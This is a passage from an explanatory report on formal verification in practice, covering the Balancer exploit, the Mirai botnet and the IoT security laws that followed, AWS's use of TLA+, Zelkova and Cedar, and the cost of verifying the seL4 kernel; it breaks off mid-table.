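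Certora had proved that users' shares never add up to more than the recorded total, and that nobody can create new shares without adding assets to the pool. Suppose a pool has 100 tokens and 100 shares, and underpaid swaps reduce the tokens to 90. The shares still add up to 100 and nobody has created any new ones, so both properties hold. But each share is now worth 0.9 tokens instead of 1.

Certora has since named two properties that it believes would have caught the flaw. Swapping one token for another and back should never leave a user with more than they started with, and no operation should reduce the value of a share. The pool in the example violates the second property.

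### A failure of proof, or the wrong properties?

Balancer's depositors could reasonably conclude that verification had failed. The project had paid for it, along with audits and bug bounties, and still lost more than $100 million. Depositors who read that a contract has "formal verification" can't easily tell which properties were verified. Rounding was also a known danger. In April 2025 Certora itself had written that tiny rounding mistakes had cost projects over $100 million, but the old pools kept using the old arithmetic.

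Verification firms can reply that both proofs are still correct. Nobody created shares from nothing. Each of the missing properties can be stated in one sentence, and the second is little more than a requirement that the pool not lose its investors' money through trading.

That reply correctly describes what happened but makes the repair sound easier than it was. To keep its proofs manageable, Certora had replaced the pools' arithmetic functions with simplified versions, which it now says can hide small rounding errors. Even if Certora had checked the right property, the 2022 proof might have missed the flaw. For Balancer's third version, which the attack did not affect, Certora's prover still couldn't handle the full vault. The company checked the back-and-forth rule on a simplified pool and added ordinary tests where proof was too hard.

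Trail of Bits thinks fuzzing is the most effective technique for these invariants, with proof as a complement. A fuzzer runs the contract on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks whether any break a stated rule. It uses the real arithmetic, but it can miss a rare case. Trail of Bits had found the earlier rounding errors this way, and in 2021 it recommended thorough fuzzing of every rounding direction. But somebody also has to state the right rule, and Trail of Bits couldn't tell at the time whether the rounding it reported was exploitable.

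Immutable code then made the damage worse. Rekt's *Balancer* reports that the project froze its newer pools within about 20 minutes of the first alert, but its power to pause the older ones had expired. By the same account, 27 other projects had copied the flawed code. The operators of one affected blockchain, Berachain, stopped the chain and changed its rules to recover $12.86 million, much as Ethereum had done for the DAO.

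Balancer did not recover. *DeFi stalwart Balancer mulls shutdown after $130M hack* (Harrison, 2026) reports that Balancer's chief executive proposed closing the project in September 2026. Deposits had fallen from a peak of over $3 billion in 2021 to $58 million. Two weeks before the proposal, the project had disclosed a theft of over $200,000 from its original contracts, which nobody could pause either.

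### Why projects still choose audits

An audit produces a report by an agreed date and can start from code and an English description. A proof needs an exact specification first, and a change to the contract may mean redoing part of the work. Chen and colleagues wrote that blockchain languages and programs could change weekly or even daily, which made traditional methods of proof too expensive in practice. They designed K partly to avoid redoing proofs when a language changes, but people still have to revise a contract's specification when its purpose changes. A bug bounty is cheaper than either an audit or a proof because the project pays only when somebody reports a flaw.

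Audits also find serious bugs. Brener and colleagues, who are defending their own business, say that OpenZeppelin alone has identified over 700 critical and high-severity flaws before release. The figure doesn't show how many of those flaws a thief would have found. Brener and colleagues blame the Balancer failure on isolated reviews of changing code and recommend continuous work with one firm, a service OpenZeppelin sells. The dates do fit their diagnosis, since developers added the composable pools ten days after OpenZeppelin's second audit ended.

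Contracts also call one another, so a proof about one contract has to make assumptions about the others. KelpDAO, which had passed an audit, lost $292 million in 2026. According to Runtime Verification, the attackers exploited the way a separate system, LayerZero, checked messages between blockchains. They then used the stolen assets as collateral at Aave, a lending service. Proving KelpDAO's own code correct would not have prevented the theft, and the other systems can change after the proof is finished. Combinations of agent protocols raise the same problem.

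The incentives also differ from Intel's. Intel paid for its own faulty chips, but when a contract fails, much of the loss falls on its depositors, most of whom can't judge a proof. Nobody in the system pushes developers to verify contracts the way browsers pushed websites to adopt HTTPS. Anyone can put a contract on Ethereum, and the network runs it whether or not it has a proof. Buterin's $10 million limit was advice that the network didn't enforce.

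AI is now making smart contracts easier both to check and to attack. In early 2026 Peng and colleagues tested AI agents on the flaws behind 22 recent thefts, and the best agent detected 65 percent of the flaws. Current models are much stronger, and some can also write proofs. But thieves can use the same models to find flaws in old contracts that nobody can repair. In September 2026 the operators of the Harmony blockchain announced that they would shut it down, citing threats from "state actors and AI agents".

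## Connected devices: from the Mirai botnet to legal requirements

In 2016, the Mirai botnet used hundreds of thousands of cheap cameras and home routers to attack companies that had no part in making or buying them. Unlike people who lose money they deposited in a smart contract, these companies had not chosen to take the risk. The main weakness was that every unit of a model often shipped with the same password. Britain banned such passwords seven and a half years later.

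### Sixty-two logins

Mirai was a botnet, a collection of hijacked machines that an operator commands over the internet. Its software scanned for devices that accepted remote logins and tried ten name-and-password pairs from a list of 62, many of them factory defaults. If one worked, the device joined the botnet and began scanning for other devices.

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) tracked the botnet's spread by monitoring 4.7 million internet addresses for Mirai's distinctive probes. It recorded 834 devices scanning within the first minute and about 64,500 infections within 20 hours. The botnet held 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September 2016 and briefly reached 600,000 in late November. Most of the devices the study identified were security cameras, video recorders and home routers.

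The operators used them for denial-of-service attacks, which send a target so much traffic that it can't answer real users. An attack on the blog Krebs on Security that September peaked at 623 gigabits per second. If the whole botnet took part, each device had to send only 2 to 3 megabits per second, about as much as one video stream.

On 21 October 2016 attackers targeted Dyn, which ran domain name servers for Twitter, Netflix, PayPal and many others. The sites were working, but browsers couldn't look up their addresses. Kephart reports in *The DDoS Attack on Dyn's DNS Infrastructure* that at the peak about 75 percent of one monitoring company's test points got no answer from Dyn. The first wave lasted about two hours and the second about one, according to eWeek's *Why Massive DNS Attack Didn't Shut Down Internet*.

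Dyn first said the attack involved tens of millions of addresses, but later estimated that about 100,000 devices were infected, according to Dark Reading's *DDoS On Dyn Used Malicious TCP, UDP Traffic* (2016). Antonakakis and colleagues matched 71 percent of a sample of attacking addresses to Mirai, so other machines may also have taken part. The researchers think the attacker was probably targeting gaming services such as PlayStation's and disrupted Dyn's other customers by accident.

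### Why nobody fixed the cameras

Owners had few signs that anything was wrong. Most infected devices searched for other devices to infect at an estimated rate below 250 bytes per second, though the true rate was somewhat higher. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the malware could reinfect it if the password hadn't been changed. Makers usually had no way to contact owners, and many owners wouldn't have known how to install a fix.

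A device maker would have had to pay for better passwords or updates itself, while much of the benefit would have gone to companies like Dyn. Many of the infected devices were also in different countries from the targets. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam had 41.5 percent of the infected devices in September, while half of Mirai's targets were in the United States. Lawmakers in those three countries therefore had little reason to regulate cameras to protect American websites.

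Deutsche Telekom acted much faster when its own customers were harmed. In late November a new version of Mirai attacked home routers through a flaw in their remote-management system and caused an outage on the company's network. Deutsche Telekom soon patched the routers through automatic updates. Other network operators seem to have acted too. Infections at Telefónica Colombia fell by 98.5 percent between September and February, and the whole botnet shrank to about 100,000 devices.

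At that point governments had not yet written any of the rules that followed. But Mirai's code had been public since September 2016, dozens of variants were in circulation, and shops were still selling devices with the weakness Mirai exploited.

### From advice to law

The British government published a voluntary code of practice in October 2018, with 13 guidelines for device makers. ETSI, a European standards body, turned much the same list into a standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020, which was also voluntary. IoT Australia's *IoTSF makes a case for mandatory consumer IoT security* (2020) reports that the IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, argued that advice was not enough. The group had found that 86.7 percent of 330 device makers gave researchers no way to report a flaw.

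| Date | Step | Binding on makers? | Time since the attack on Dyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | UK code of practice | No | 2 years |
| January 2020 | California's connected-device law | Yes | 3 years 2 months |
| June 2020 | ETSI EN 303 645 | No | 3 years 8 months |
| April 2024 | UK product security regime | Yes | 7 years 6 months |
| August 2025 | EU security rules for radio equipment | Yes | 8 years 9 months |
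| September 2026 | EU Cyber Resilience Act: reporting duties | Yes | 9 years 10 months |
| December 2027 | EU Cyber Resilience Act: all duties | Yes | 11 years 1 month |

The lag between Mirai and legal requirements was about three years or more than eleven, depending on the rule. California's short law requires "reasonable" security features. For devices that accept logins from outside the home network, it treats a unique password, or one the user has to set, as reasonable. The British regime and the Cyber Resilience Act took longer but require more.

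The US government chose a voluntary label, the US Cyber Trust Mark, instead of a legal requirement. The Federal Communications Commission approved it in March 2024. UL Solutions, the testing company chosen to lead the scheme, withdrew in December 2025, after the commission had begun investigating the company's ties to China. A label also works only if shoppers care about it, and Mirai mostly harmed people other than those who bought the infected devices.

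### The first three provisions

EN 303 645 uses "shall" and "should" the way internet standards use MUST and SHOULD. Its first three provisions cover passwords, vulnerability reports, and software updates.

The first provision requires each device's password to be unique or set by the user. Factory-installed passwords must also resist automated guessing, so a maker that used cam0001, cam0002 and so on would fail even though every camera had a different password. This provision would have stopped the original Mirai, which relied on a short list of known logins.

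The second requires makers to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. The policy must include a contact for security researchers and timelines for acknowledging their reports and updating them on progress. Fixing the reported flaw in good time is recommended but not required.

The third deals with flaws that a good password can't protect against, such as the one in Deutsche Telekom's routers. A device must have a way to install updates securely, unless it is too limited to support one. The maker must also publish how long it will provide updates.

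British law made only part of this binding. Since 29 April 2024, makers have had to avoid universal passwords, publish a contact for reporting security problems, and state a minimum period for security updates. The law doesn't set the length of that period, so a maker can comply by accurately stating a very short one. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Importers and retailers also have duties.

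### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's law goes much further. It covers almost any hardware or software that connects to a network, with exceptions for sectors that have their own rules, such as medical devices. From 11 December 2027, makers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, and provide free security updates, usually for at least five years. Stanislavova (2026), in *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and confirms that the 2027 date still stood in early December 2026.

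The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Suppose a camera maker learns on a Monday at noon that criminals are using a flaw in its product. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, it then has to:

1. send an early warning by noon on Tuesday;
2. send a fuller notification by noon on Thursday;
3. send a final report within 14 days of having a fix.

The reports go to a national response team and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single website. The disclosure policy in EN 303 645 covers a different process, in which outsiders report flaws to the maker.

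Products sold before December 2027 don't have to meet the new design rules, so cameras already in people's homes may stay insecure for years. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* notes that the reporting duties do apply to these older products if they are still on the market.

The detailed standards are late. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ETSI began the approval process for 17 of them only in August 2026. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, the first standard was published on 18 November, less than 13 months before makers have to comply in full. A camera takes time to design, so some makers will have to start before they know exactly what will count as compliance.

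### Did makers change?

The best long-run evidence is a yearly survey published by the IoT Security Foundation. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) draws its sample from retailers' best-seller lists around the world and looks online for each maker's vulnerability disclosure policy. In 2025, 199 of 491 makers had one.

| Year | Makers with a way to report flaws |
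|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% |
| 2019 | 13.3% |
| 2020 | 18.9% |
| 2021 | 21.6% |
| 2022 | 27.1% |
| 2023 | 24.0% |
| 2024 | 35.6% |
| 2025 | 40.5% |

The share of makers with a policy rose by about 4.4 percentage points a year from 2018 to 2022 and by about 4.5 from 2022 to 2025, so the British law that took effect in April 2024 hardly changed the pace. The jump in 2024 makes the law's effect look larger than it was because it followed a drop caused by a much larger sample in 2023. If nothing else changes, every maker will have a policy by about 2040, though Panesar and colleagues expect the Cyber Resilience Act to speed this up.

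The law's influence is clearer in the policies' content. The researchers also check whether a maker gives timelines for its replies, a test they based on the British requirements. The share that passed more than doubled in 2024, to 21 percent, and rose to 28 percent in 2025. Some of the new policies refer to the British act by name.

Retailers could press device makers to improve security, as browsers did with websites, because they can refuse to stock a product. At six British retailers, the share of popular device makers with a policy rose from 73 percent in 2024 to 86 percent in 2025. The share reached 100 percent at Currys, John Lewis and Argos, but only 60 percent at Amazon UK.

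However, the share at three American retailers rose even more, from 45 to 78 percent, without a comparable federal law. Part of that increase probably comes from a change in the sample, because the researchers cut the number of makers they checked at Walmart from 29 to 15. British rules may also have helped American shoppers, since a maker that writes a policy for one country can use it everywhere. The survey examines makers' websites, not regulators' actions, so it can't separate the effect of enforcement from that of publicity.

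Huawei, ZTE, Dahua and ZyXEL, four of the six makers with the most identifiable devices in Mirai, now have policies. Policies are less common among smaller and newer companies. Only 16 of the 68 makers added in 2025 had one. The researchers found a vehicle tracker with no brand on Walmart's site, and another product whose brand's website sold trousers. Laws can do little about makers that nobody can find unless they also hold retailers responsible.

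The survey counts companies rather than devices sold, so it probably makes the market look worse than it is for a typical buyer. Consumer Reports' *Who Ya' Gonna Call?* separately checked 75 makers of popular devices and found that only 28 percent lacked an easily found contact. David Rogers, who co-wrote the survey, also led the drafting of the British code, but his team publishes its data, so anyone can check it.

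Makers that sell to businesses did much better, as 44 of 48 had policies. This fits the idea that incentives were the problem, because business customers can ask about security before they sign a contract. These makers may also have done better because they are larger and better organised.

### Box-ticking, small makers and volunteers

A company can publish a policy without reading the reports it receives. Some new policies are in the legal section of a website, where researchers are unlikely to look. Tefal printed a link to its policy in product manuals, but the link was dead by 2025. Peloton, which makes connected exercise bikes, answered only 11 percent of reports within the times its reporting platform recommends.

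Panesar and colleagues think a draft European standard could make this worse. It would let a maker use its ordinary customer-service address for security reports, a practice they say has been disastrous in the past. The draft also asks for someone to coordinate the response only "where appropriate".

These are good reasons to test how makers respond, but a neglected policy can still help. It tells researchers where to send a report and gives them a written promise to cite if the maker ignores it. It is also harder to comply in name only with a ban on shared passwords, since anyone can buy two cameras and compare their passwords.

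Cost is a more serious complaint. *Cyber Resilience Act* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by the software developer Ron Elemans, who calls the 2027 requirements "extremely heavy". He objects to having to provide five years of free updates without raising the operating-system requirements, and says the five years start again with each purchase. For a small company selling a cheap app, that could cost more than the app earns.

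The Act makes some allowances. Most makers can assess their own products, and only higher-risk ones such as firewalls need an outside assessor. A software company can limit its fixes to the newest version if existing users can move to it without paying for the upgrade or for changes to their equipment. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. These concessions reduce the paperwork and the risk, but somebody still has to write the updates. The law is meant to ensure that this happens, since Mirai was the result of companies selling devices without paying for their upkeep.

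Open-source developers worried instead that they would become liable for code they gave away. The Act doesn't cover people who publish code without commercial activity. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties and can't be fined. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page says these bodies will report "once applicable", so their duty to report did not start in September, when the manufacturers' did.

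When criminals exploit a flaw in an open-source component, each company whose product is affected must report it, but the volunteers who wrote the component don't have to. The volunteers may still receive urgent questions from all the companies on the same day, and the Act doesn't require the companies to pay them for answering.

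## Amazon Web Services: formal methods without a public disaster

Intel set up its verification group after a recall, and governments regulated connected devices after Mirai. Amazon Web Services (AWS) seems not to have needed such a shock. Its engineers began using TLA+ in 2011 because bugs persisted in systems that the company considered successful. AWS is therefore a useful test of whether adoption requires a public failure, although the company also had a serious outage that year.

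### Thirty-five steps to lost data

AWS keeps copies of its customers' data on several machines, which have to agree on the latest version even when messages get lost and servers restart. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) describes how AWS came to check such designs. Chris Newcombe had designed and reviewed several of these systems and was unhappy with the bugs that remained. He had assumed that formal methods suited only tiny problems, until the researcher Pamela Zave used the modelling language Alloy to find serious bugs in a well-known protocol from MIT. Newcombe tried Alloy but couldn't find a practical way to use it to describe some of Amazon's data structures. He then came across TLA+ in the appendix of a research paper.

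His colleagues had little time for it until DynamoDB, a database that AWS launched in January 2012. Tim Rath had designed the way DynamoDB copies data and survives failures. He had tested this design on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages, run it under heavy load for long periods, and written informal proofs. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker, running on ten machines, found a sequence of failures and recovery steps that could lose data. The shortest sequence had 35 steps.

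Tests miss a bug like this because there are too many possible sequences of steps to try. Suppose only two things can happen at each step, and only one sequence of 35 steps loses data. There are 2³⁵ sequences, about 34 billion, so a test that tries 1,000 random ones a second would take about 400 days on average to find the one that loses data. With three possibilities per step, it would take about 1.6 million years.

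A model checker has far less work to do because many sequences lead to the same state. If servers A and B both restart, the system often ends up in the same state whichever restarts first, so the checker continues from that state only once.

Rare events happen often at Amazon's scale. S3, the AWS storage service, was handling 1.1 million requests a second by about 2013. At that rate, an event with a one-in-a-billion chance per request would have happened about every 15 minutes.

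An earlier version of the engineers' account, *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (2014), lists results for six components. PlusCal is a notation closer to ordinary programming than TLA+ is, and a tool translates it into TLA+.

| System | What engineers modelled | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | Network algorithm | 804 lines, PlusCal | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
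| S3 | Moving data between machines | 645 lines, PlusCal | 1 bug, and another in the first fix |
| DynamoDB | Copying data and tracking members | 939 lines, TLA+ | 3 bugs |
| EBS (virtual disks) | Managing volumes | 102 lines, PlusCal | 3 bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Shared data structure | 223 lines, PlusCal | No bugs found, one missed |
| Internal lock manager | Copying data and changing members | 318 lines, TLA+ | 1 bug, and a safe optimisation |

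The engineers missed the bug because it broke a rule that something must eventually happen, and they had checked only rules about what must never happen. They had also checked the designs but not the code. According to Newcombe and colleagues, engineers usually ask how they know the code matches the verified design, and the answer is that they don't know whether it does.

To win over other teams, Newcombe and Rath called their talk "Debugging Designs" and avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof". A team working on S3 asked for help right after the talk. Another engineer spent two weeks learning TLA+ and modelling an algorithm with a known bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. The model checker found the bug in seconds, then showed that the fix his team had reviewed didn't work.

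By the time of the 2015 account, seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and managers were setting aside time for it. Engineers from entry level up had obtained useful results within two to three weeks. This figure probably makes TLA+ look easier to learn than it is, because most early users had a difficult problem and a strong interest in solving it.

### The outage of April 2011

AWS did have a public disaster in 2011. On 21 April, during a network upgrade, its staff sent traffic onto a backup network too small to carry it. Many servers that held EBS volumes, the virtual disks attached to AWS's rented computers, lost contact with the servers holding their copies. When the connection returned, they all searched at once for space to make new copies, used up the spare capacity, and kept searching.

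AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption* (2011) also describes a race condition (a bug that depends on the timing of events) that crashed more servers under this load. About 13 percent of the volumes in the affected zone stopped working, and AWS could not restore 0.07 percent of the zone's volumes in a consistent state.

Neither Newcombe and colleagues nor Marc Brooker, who worked on EBS at the time, give this outage as a reason for trying TLA+. In *Getting into formal specification, and getting my team into it too*, Brooker (2022) recalls code that ran well for months and then went wrong in many ways at once after a network failure or a change elsewhere. His team spent a day drawing all the possible states on a whiteboard. He wanted to know whether the result would always work, and tried Alloy and another tool, Spin, before a talk by Newcombe and Rath led him to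 TLA+.

The outage did influence the later design of Physalia, a database that supports EBS. Brooker, Chen and Ping (2020), in *Millions of Tiny Databases*, say it inspired Physalia's limit on how many customers a single failure can affect. According to slides by Brooker (2024), the Physalia team used TLA+ to understand, check and document its protocols.

Recurring bugs inside the company therefore seem to be the main reason individual engineers started using formal methods. The outage may have made managers more willing to support them, but that connection does not appear in any of these accounts. At most, the case shows that engineers can adopt formal methods without a public failure of the kind those methods would have prevented. The April outage was mainly an overload, which TLA+ was poorly suited to predict.

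### Easier tools and faster code

As more teams tried TLA+, many engineers struggled with it because it looks more like mathematics than programming. In response, AWS has since 2019 developed P, a language in which engineers describe a system as state machines that send one another messages (Brooker and Desai, 2025, *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*). This resembles how Amazon's developers already think about their services.

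The S3 team used P for a difficult change that AWS announced in 2020. Previously, a customer who replaced a file might briefly still get the old version. The team wanted every read to return the latest one, and P helped it remove several design bugs before release. In 2023 the P developers added PObserve, which takes logs from a running system and checks whether the specification allows the recorded events. This covers only behaviour that occurred, but it connects the design to the code.

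AWS also uses lighter methods that work directly on code. In property-based testing, as in smart contract fuzzing, a tool generates random operations to try to break a stated rule, such as "a read returns whatever was last saved under that name". For ShardStore, part of S3's storage system, the team also simulated hardware failures and automatically shortened failed tests. A test that failed after 500 operations might be reduced to three steps that still cause the failure: saving a file, crashing and reading the file back.

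Another method, deterministic simulation, runs a whole distributed system in one controlled process. Engineers can repeat an exact order of messages and failures, including one that previously caused a bug. Neither method covers every case, but developers can use both without writing a proof.

Formal methods also let engineers make changes that would otherwise have been too risky. Modelling in P and TLA+ showed that Aurora, an AWS database, could complete some transactions with 1.5 network round trips instead of two. Engineers also used a theorem prover to show that faster RSA encryption code was correct. This code increased throughput by up to 94 percent on one of Amazon's processors.

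These gains help explain why AWS kept paying for the work. A manager can see that the same machines handle more encryption, while outages that didn't happen are hard to measure.

### Zelkova and the open storage buckets

AWS also uses automated proof to check settings its customers write. S3 keeps files in containers called buckets, and a policy determines who can read or change them. A request succeeds only if a rule allows it and no rule denies it.

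Backes, Bolignano and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, a tool that turns a policy into a logical formula. One of their examples is a bucket for a university course, cs240, with two rules:

1. Allow anyone to read any file in cs240.
2. Deny students access to Answer.pdf.

If p is the person asking and r is the file, the policy allows a read when this formula is true:

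(r is in cs240) ∧ ¬(p is a student ∧ r is Answer.pdf)

To check whether the bucket is open to the public, one can add the condition that p is neither a student nor a teaching assistant. An SMT solver then looks for values that make the whole formula true, or proves that none exist. Here, a request for Answer.pdf from a member of the public makes the formula true. Rule 2 blocks only students, so anyone else can read the answers.

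Suppose the owner changes rule 1 to allow only students and teaching assistants. The formula now requires p to belong to one of those groups, while the added condition requires p to belong to neither. No value of p can satisfy both, so the solver has proved that no stranger can read any file in the bucket, without trying every possible person and file.

Simpler checkers search a policy's text for suspicious patterns, such as a wildcard that stands for "anyone", and can misjudge what its rules do together. Backes and colleagues give the example of a message queue that accepts messages from anyone as long as they come from one named source. A policy with a slightly different operator looks almost the same, but it checks the source only if the request includes one, so anyone can send messages by leaving the source out.

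In 2018 AWS services called Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. It answered 99 percent of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds, and returned "unknown" if the solver ran out of time. Customers didn't need to know formal logic, because the S3 website labelled each bucket "Public" or "Not public".

The term "public" still needed a definition. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that AWS looks for a limited set of accounts, networks or users that a policy trusts, and treats any access beyond that set as public. Network addresses complicate this, because a policy that trusts a company's own network may cover a great many addresses.

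Around 2017, several organisations accidentally left private data in S3 buckets that anyone on the internet could read, usually because of their own settings rather than a break-in at Amazon. AWS later introduced Block Public Access. According to the talk summary *Semantic Analysis of AWS Access Control*, this feature uses Zelkova to stop customers from accidentally making buckets public.

Backes and colleagues give the growing complexity of customers' policies as the reason for Zelkova. The exposures may well have influenced AWS's decision to build it into S3, although they do not say so and the claim is not in the talk summary either. Zelkova is therefore weaker evidence than TLA+ for adoption without public failure.

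### A language designed for proof

Zelkova had to work with an existing policy language whose wildcards make some questions very hard for a solver. Cedar, which AWS introduced in 2023, was a new language, so its designers could make it easier to analyse. Developers use Cedar to write permissions for their own applications, and can also use it to restrict an AI agent's tool calls. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) lists the language's design goals as ease of use, speed, safety and suitability for analysis.

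The team built Cedar in three parts:

1. They wrote a simple, executable model of how Cedar makes decisions, and proved properties of it. One such property is that a rule forbidding access always overrides a rule permitting it.
2. They wrote the production version separately in Rust, a language suited to fast and reliable software.
3. They gave both versions the same randomly generated policies and requests, and compared the answers.

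Suppose one rule lets students read a file and another forbids access to anyone who is suspended. If Alice is a suspended student, the model denies her request. If the Rust version allows it, at least one version has a bug, and the team can investigate before releasing the code. The first model was written in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proof, and the team later moved to Lean.

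Random tests can miss a rare disagreement, so the comparison does not prove that the Rust code is correct. But Cedar's decision depends only on the policies and data it receives with a request, not on a long history of failures and restarts, so random tests have a better chance of finding a mistake than they had with DynamoDB. AWS publishes the model and the tests along with the code, so outsiders can repeat the comparison.

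### The outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, where TLA+ had its first big success at Amazon, set off a major outage in AWS's northern Virginia region. Customers' software could no longer find the database's network address.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that one program regularly produced plans that listed which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, called enactors, installed those plans. The failure went as follows:

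1. An enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but was then slow to install it.
2. Meanwhile, a second enactor installed a much newer plan.
3. The slow enactor, relying on its earlier check, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second enactor then deleted plans that were far out of date, including the one now in use.

This left DynamoDB's domain name without an IP address, and the automation couldn't repair the damage. The faulty lock and the DAO's withdrawal function had the same weakness of relying on an outdated check.

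In *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, Demirbas (2025) reproduced the failure as a violation of the invariant that the active plan is never deleted. An early version of his model treated each enactor's work as one uninterrupted step. No race could occur in that version, so it would have passed the check even though the real system was faulty. The model checker found the violation when he split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up.

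When the part of DynamoDB that assigned network addresses failed, AWS had no formal model of it, as Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, acknowledged in a talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. AWS had modelled many other parts of DynamoDB. These included the core protocol for copying data, according to a 2022 Amazon paper quoted in the mailing-list discussion *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage* (2025).

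After the outage, Howard's team built a TLA+ model with help from Amazon's AI assistant, Q. They found that the original design had been correct, but the code had diverged from it over the years. Howard therefore doubted that a model written at the start would have prevented the outage. His team used Q to compare the new model with the production code and found the differences that caused the race condition, along with some harmless simplifications. The corrected automation was running in every region by 28 October.

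The correct addresses were back after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the wider disruption lasted almost 12 hours more. A system that manages Amazon's physical servers had to reconnect to a huge number of them at once. Many attempts timed out, and the retries added to the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart machines to break the cycle.

Ten years earlier, Newcombe and colleagues had written that they knew of no feasible way to model this kind of collapse. Brooker and Desai report that AWS now studies it with simulations, but they say the available tools are still at an early stage.

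### What depends on having one owner

Nearly everything known about this case comes from AWS staff. They describe bugs they found with their models but rarely mention abandoned projects or specifications that weren't worth the effort. AWS publishes summaries of its largest outages, but these don't show whether systems with formal models fail less often than others. The specific bugs are more convincing than the general claims of success, and so is Howard's admission that a model might not have helped. The company's continued spending suggests that its managers find the work valuable, but doesn't show how much it reduces failures.

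AWS could also adopt these methods more easily than most companies. It designs its services, writes the code and operates the machines, so a team that finds a design error can correct it without persuading other companies. Outages hurt customers, but AWS also loses money and reputation. It can employ specialists and spread the cost of a tool such as P over many services. Even so, Brooker and Desai name the steep learning curve and the need for specialised expertise among the main barriers.

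When many companies implement a protocol, no single manager can set aside engineers' time at all of them. The companies can still share a model of the design, and Cedar offers a practical way to use one. If the protocol's maintainers publish an executable model, each company can compare its own product with it, whatever programming language the product is written in. Cedar is now a project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body for open-source software, according to CNCF's *Cedar*.

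Someone would have to keep the shared model up to date, and each company would have to retest its code after every change. DynamoDB's code drifted from its design even within Amazon, which had many experienced TLA+ users. Independent companies would probably find such drift harder to notice, because they usually can't inspect one another's code or logs.

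## The cost of proof: the seL4 kernel and software written by AI agents

Amazon's engineers mostly checked designs and relied on tests for the code. Proving that code is correct takes far more expert time. The best-documented figures come from seL4, an operating-system kernel that a research team in Australia finished verifying in 2009. The proof took about 20 person-years. In 2026 an engineer at a German security company had AI agents write and verify security software with a few hours of supervision per module, although the agents proved much less about most of it than the Australian team proved about seL4.

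### Three versions of one kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a mistake there can undermine every program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which does as little as possible. It manages memory and processor time, passes messages between programs and controls what each program may access. Device drivers run outside the kernel as ordinary programs. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code.

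Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe three versions of the kernel:

1. The abstract specification, 4,900 lines long, defines what each request to the kernel does, but not how.
2. The executable specification, 13,000 lines long, adds the data structures and algorithms. The team generated it from a prototype in the programming language Haskell.
3. The C code is the version that runs. The team wrote it by hand to make it fast.

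They then used Isabelle to prove that each lower version can do only what the version above it allows. Suppose the abstract specification lets the kernel run any program that is ready. The executable version picks the program at the front of a queue, and the C code finds that program by following pointers. The proof has to show that the queue contains only ready programs and that the pointers lead to the right one. The team proved more than 150 invariants of this kind. Each had to remain true after every kernel operation, including operations that seemed unrelated to it.

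The result is called functional correctness. If the proof's assumptions hold, the C code does only what the abstract specification allows. It then never crashes or gets stuck in a loop, and no program can take over the kernel by sending it malformed data.

The team assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache handling and hardware were all correct. Trustworthy Systems, the group that created seL4, counts 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C as verified. Researchers later removed some of these assumptions. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) reports a proof that the compiled program matches the C code, as well as proofs about access control and information leaks.

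The kernel can still fail where its proofs rely on assumptions. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a possible crash on 32-bit Arm processors, because the kernel did not check whether memory was still in use before doing cache maintenance. Cache handling was on the 2009 list of assumptions. According to the Foundation's *seL4 News*, the next release followed an audit of code outside the proofs, and Anthropic had reported a number of the problems.

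### Twenty person-years, and then the changes

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took 20 person-years, of which about 9 went into general tools and libraries and 11 into seL4 itself. It came to 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 23 for every line of C. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel, verified with the same methods, to need 6 person-years of proof.

The seL4 team argued that its proof was cheap. Heiser (2009), a member of the team, put the cost at $6 million, compared with $87 million for certification at EAL6, the second-highest level of an international scheme for evaluating security products. But nobody had put seL4 through that certification, and the $87 million comes from multiplying 8,700 lines of code by an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 a line. Most software never gets such a certificate, so for most companies the relevant alternative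 was ordinary development, which by a standard cost model's estimate would take about 4 person-years for a kernel of this size.

Before verification began in earnest, student projects and an attempt to move the kernel to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in its C code, and verification found 144 more. Many were simple mistakes, such as typos and missing checks, but they were often serious enough to crash the kernel or create a security hole.

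Changing the kernel meant repairing the proof, and the cost depended less on how much code changed than on how many invariants the change disturbed:

| Change to seL4 | Work on the kernel | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
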